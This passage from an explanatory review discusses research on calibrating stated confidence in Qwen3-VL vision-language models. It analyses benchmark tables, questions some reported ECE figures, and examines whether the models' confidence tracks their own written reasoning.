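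Xiao and colleagues checked the measure by generating 1,500 image descriptions and having a Gemini model judge them. It separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.746, which is useful but far from perfect. The measure is also not a probability. Before using it, they rescale it against the other replies in the same training batch, so its average is about 0.5 even if every description in the batch is right. The stated visual confidence may therefore help to locate errors, but there is little reason to read 80% as an 80% chance that the description is right.

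They trained on 12,000 questions and tested on thirteen benchmarks. The table gives averages for Qwen3-VL-4B, with a version that uses a single confidence and the Brier reward for comparison:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 51.6% | 42.1% | 0.524 |
| Single confidence | 70.4% | 16.7% | 0.694 |
| Two confidences, no visual reward | 70.1% | 16.4% | 0.682 |
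| Full method | 72.7% | 9.8% | 0.763 |

Asking for two scores had almost no effect until the reward also supervised the visual score. The full method also penalizes uncertain words more strongly in descriptions that lead to wrong answers.

Much of the fall in ECE comes from better answers. Accuracy rose by 21 points and ECE fell by 32. If the model was overconfident throughout before training, higher accuracy accounts for about two-thirds of the fall and lower confidence for the rest. The AUROC is stronger evidence that the stated confidence became more informative.

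Some of the figures from before training are doubtful. On two of the thirteen benchmarks, including the geometry set discussed earlier, the ECE is hard to reconcile with the model's accuracy. Without those two, average ECE still falls from 37% to 11%, so the improvement for this model does not depend on them. The result for the larger Qwen3-VL-8B is less clear. Its average accuracy before training is 61.0% and its ECE is 40.1%, which would require a mean confidence of 101% if the model were overconfident throughout. The paper's text instead gives this ECE as 20.4%. After training, ECE is 7.1%, so calibration improved either way, but by an uncertain amount.

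The low averages also hide differences between benchmarks. The trained 4B model has an average ECE of 9.8%, but its ECE is 1.7% on a set of general-knowledge questions about photographs and 33.5% on the academic questions of MMMU-Pro.

### Does confidence reflect the reasoning?

A trained model may still give high confidence to an answer after writing many visible mistakes. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) investigated whether a model's stated confidence depends on what it has just written. They call the written description, reasoning and answer together a trajectory. They compared the original Qwen3-VL models with versions trained with VL-Calibration.

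The first test replaced one part of the trajectory with alternative versions and compared the distributions of confidence. For the original 4B model, changing the description left the distribution nearly the same in about 40% of comparisons. After training, that share rose to between 82% and 90%. But the instructions for writing the alternatives required each description to be consistent with the image and to keep the same answer. Confidence should not change much between two accurate descriptions, so this result is weak evidence of a fault.

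Second, they masked some or all of the model's reasoning, but not its answer, when it stated its confidence. Confidence fell modestly as they masked up to 75% of the words, then rose again when they masked all of them. Third, they looked for phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which appeared in 22.5% of the original 4B model's trajectories and 57.2% of the trained model's. Confidence did not systematically fall after these phrases. It need not always fall, because correcting a mistake is a good reason for higher confidence.

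Yang and colleagues summarise the effects with two trajectory-grounding scores. The self score is the model's average confidence when it can use its own reasoning, minus its average confidence when all of that reasoning is masked. The pair score is average confidence after a good passage, minus average confidence after a copy with one error in the description, reasoning or answer. Both can range from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over ten benchmarks:

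| Model | ECE | AUROC | Self score | Pair score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, before training | 0.432 | 0.537 | 0.043 | 0.059 |
| 4B, after training | 0.116 | 0.764 | −0.012 | 0.053 |
| 8B, before training | 0.402 | 0.561 | 0.079 | 0.084 |
| 8B, after training | 0.081 | 0.768 | −0.018 | 0.065 |

Yang and colleagues measured the grounding scores themselves but copied the ECE and AUROC values from Xiao and colleagues, so the doubts about the 8B model apply here too. For the 8B model, access to its own reasoning raised average confidence by 7.9 points before training and lowered it by 1.8 points afterwards. The interval for the second figure is −2.9 to −0.5 points, so the effect is probably real but very small. For the trained 4B model, the interval includes zero.

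The self score averages increases and decreases in confidence, so it does not support their interpretation that a positive score means confidence is grounded in reasoning and a score near zero means confidence is unaffected by it. Suppose sound reasoning raises a model's confidence by 20 points and flawed reasoning lowers it by 20 points. If half the trajectories are flawed, the self score is zero, even though the model is using its reasoning well. A negative score could even be desirable in an overconfident model that becomes more cautious after reading its own work.

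The pair score avoids this problem, since a good passage should always receive more confidence than a flawed copy. It remained positive on all ten benchmarks but averaged only five to eight points, perhaps partly because the errors were subtle. In the descriptions and reasoning, the flawed copies typically changed fewer than 2% of the words, and another model that compared the two versions identified the flawed one only 72% to 76% of the time. Training lowered the 8B model's pair score from 0.084 to 0.065. The change for the 4B model is well within the uncertainty.

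A more basic objection is that confidence can be useful without depending on the written reasoning at all. A model might estimate from the image and the question how often it succeeds on problems of that kind. If the estimate is accurate, its confidence is calibrated, and it separates right from wrong answers to the extent that they differ in difficulty. This account fits other results from Xiao and colleagues. In the earlier test that removed the images from visual maths problems, the trained 4B model's mean confidence fell from 0.83 to 0.22. Its confidence clearly depended on whether there was an image, even if it depended little on the reasoning.

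An estimate of this kind would miss mistakes specific to a single reply, which is another example of grouping loss. Suppose a model answers 100 similar questions, each with a confidence of 0.80, and gets 80 right. In 15 replies, the reasoning contains an obvious arithmetic slip, and only 3 of those answers are right. Of the other 85 answers, 77 are right. ECE is zero, but a reader who checked the reasoning could separate the replies with the slip, which are right 20% of the time, from the rest, which are right about 91% of the time.

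The experiments by Yang and colleagues are good evidence that stated confidence in these models responds weakly to such slips. Despite this weak response, the rise in AUROC suggests that training for calibration made the confidence more useful on these benchmarks. But on two other sets of visual questions, training left the AUROC of both models almost unchanged, and the ECE of the 4B model rose from 31.7% to 35.2% on one and from 20.0% to 22.3% on the other. Comparing AUROC with the reasoning visible and masked would test more directly whether the models use their reasoning. If masking lowered AUROC, the reasoning must have helped the model tell right answers from wrong ones, even if average confidence stayed the same.
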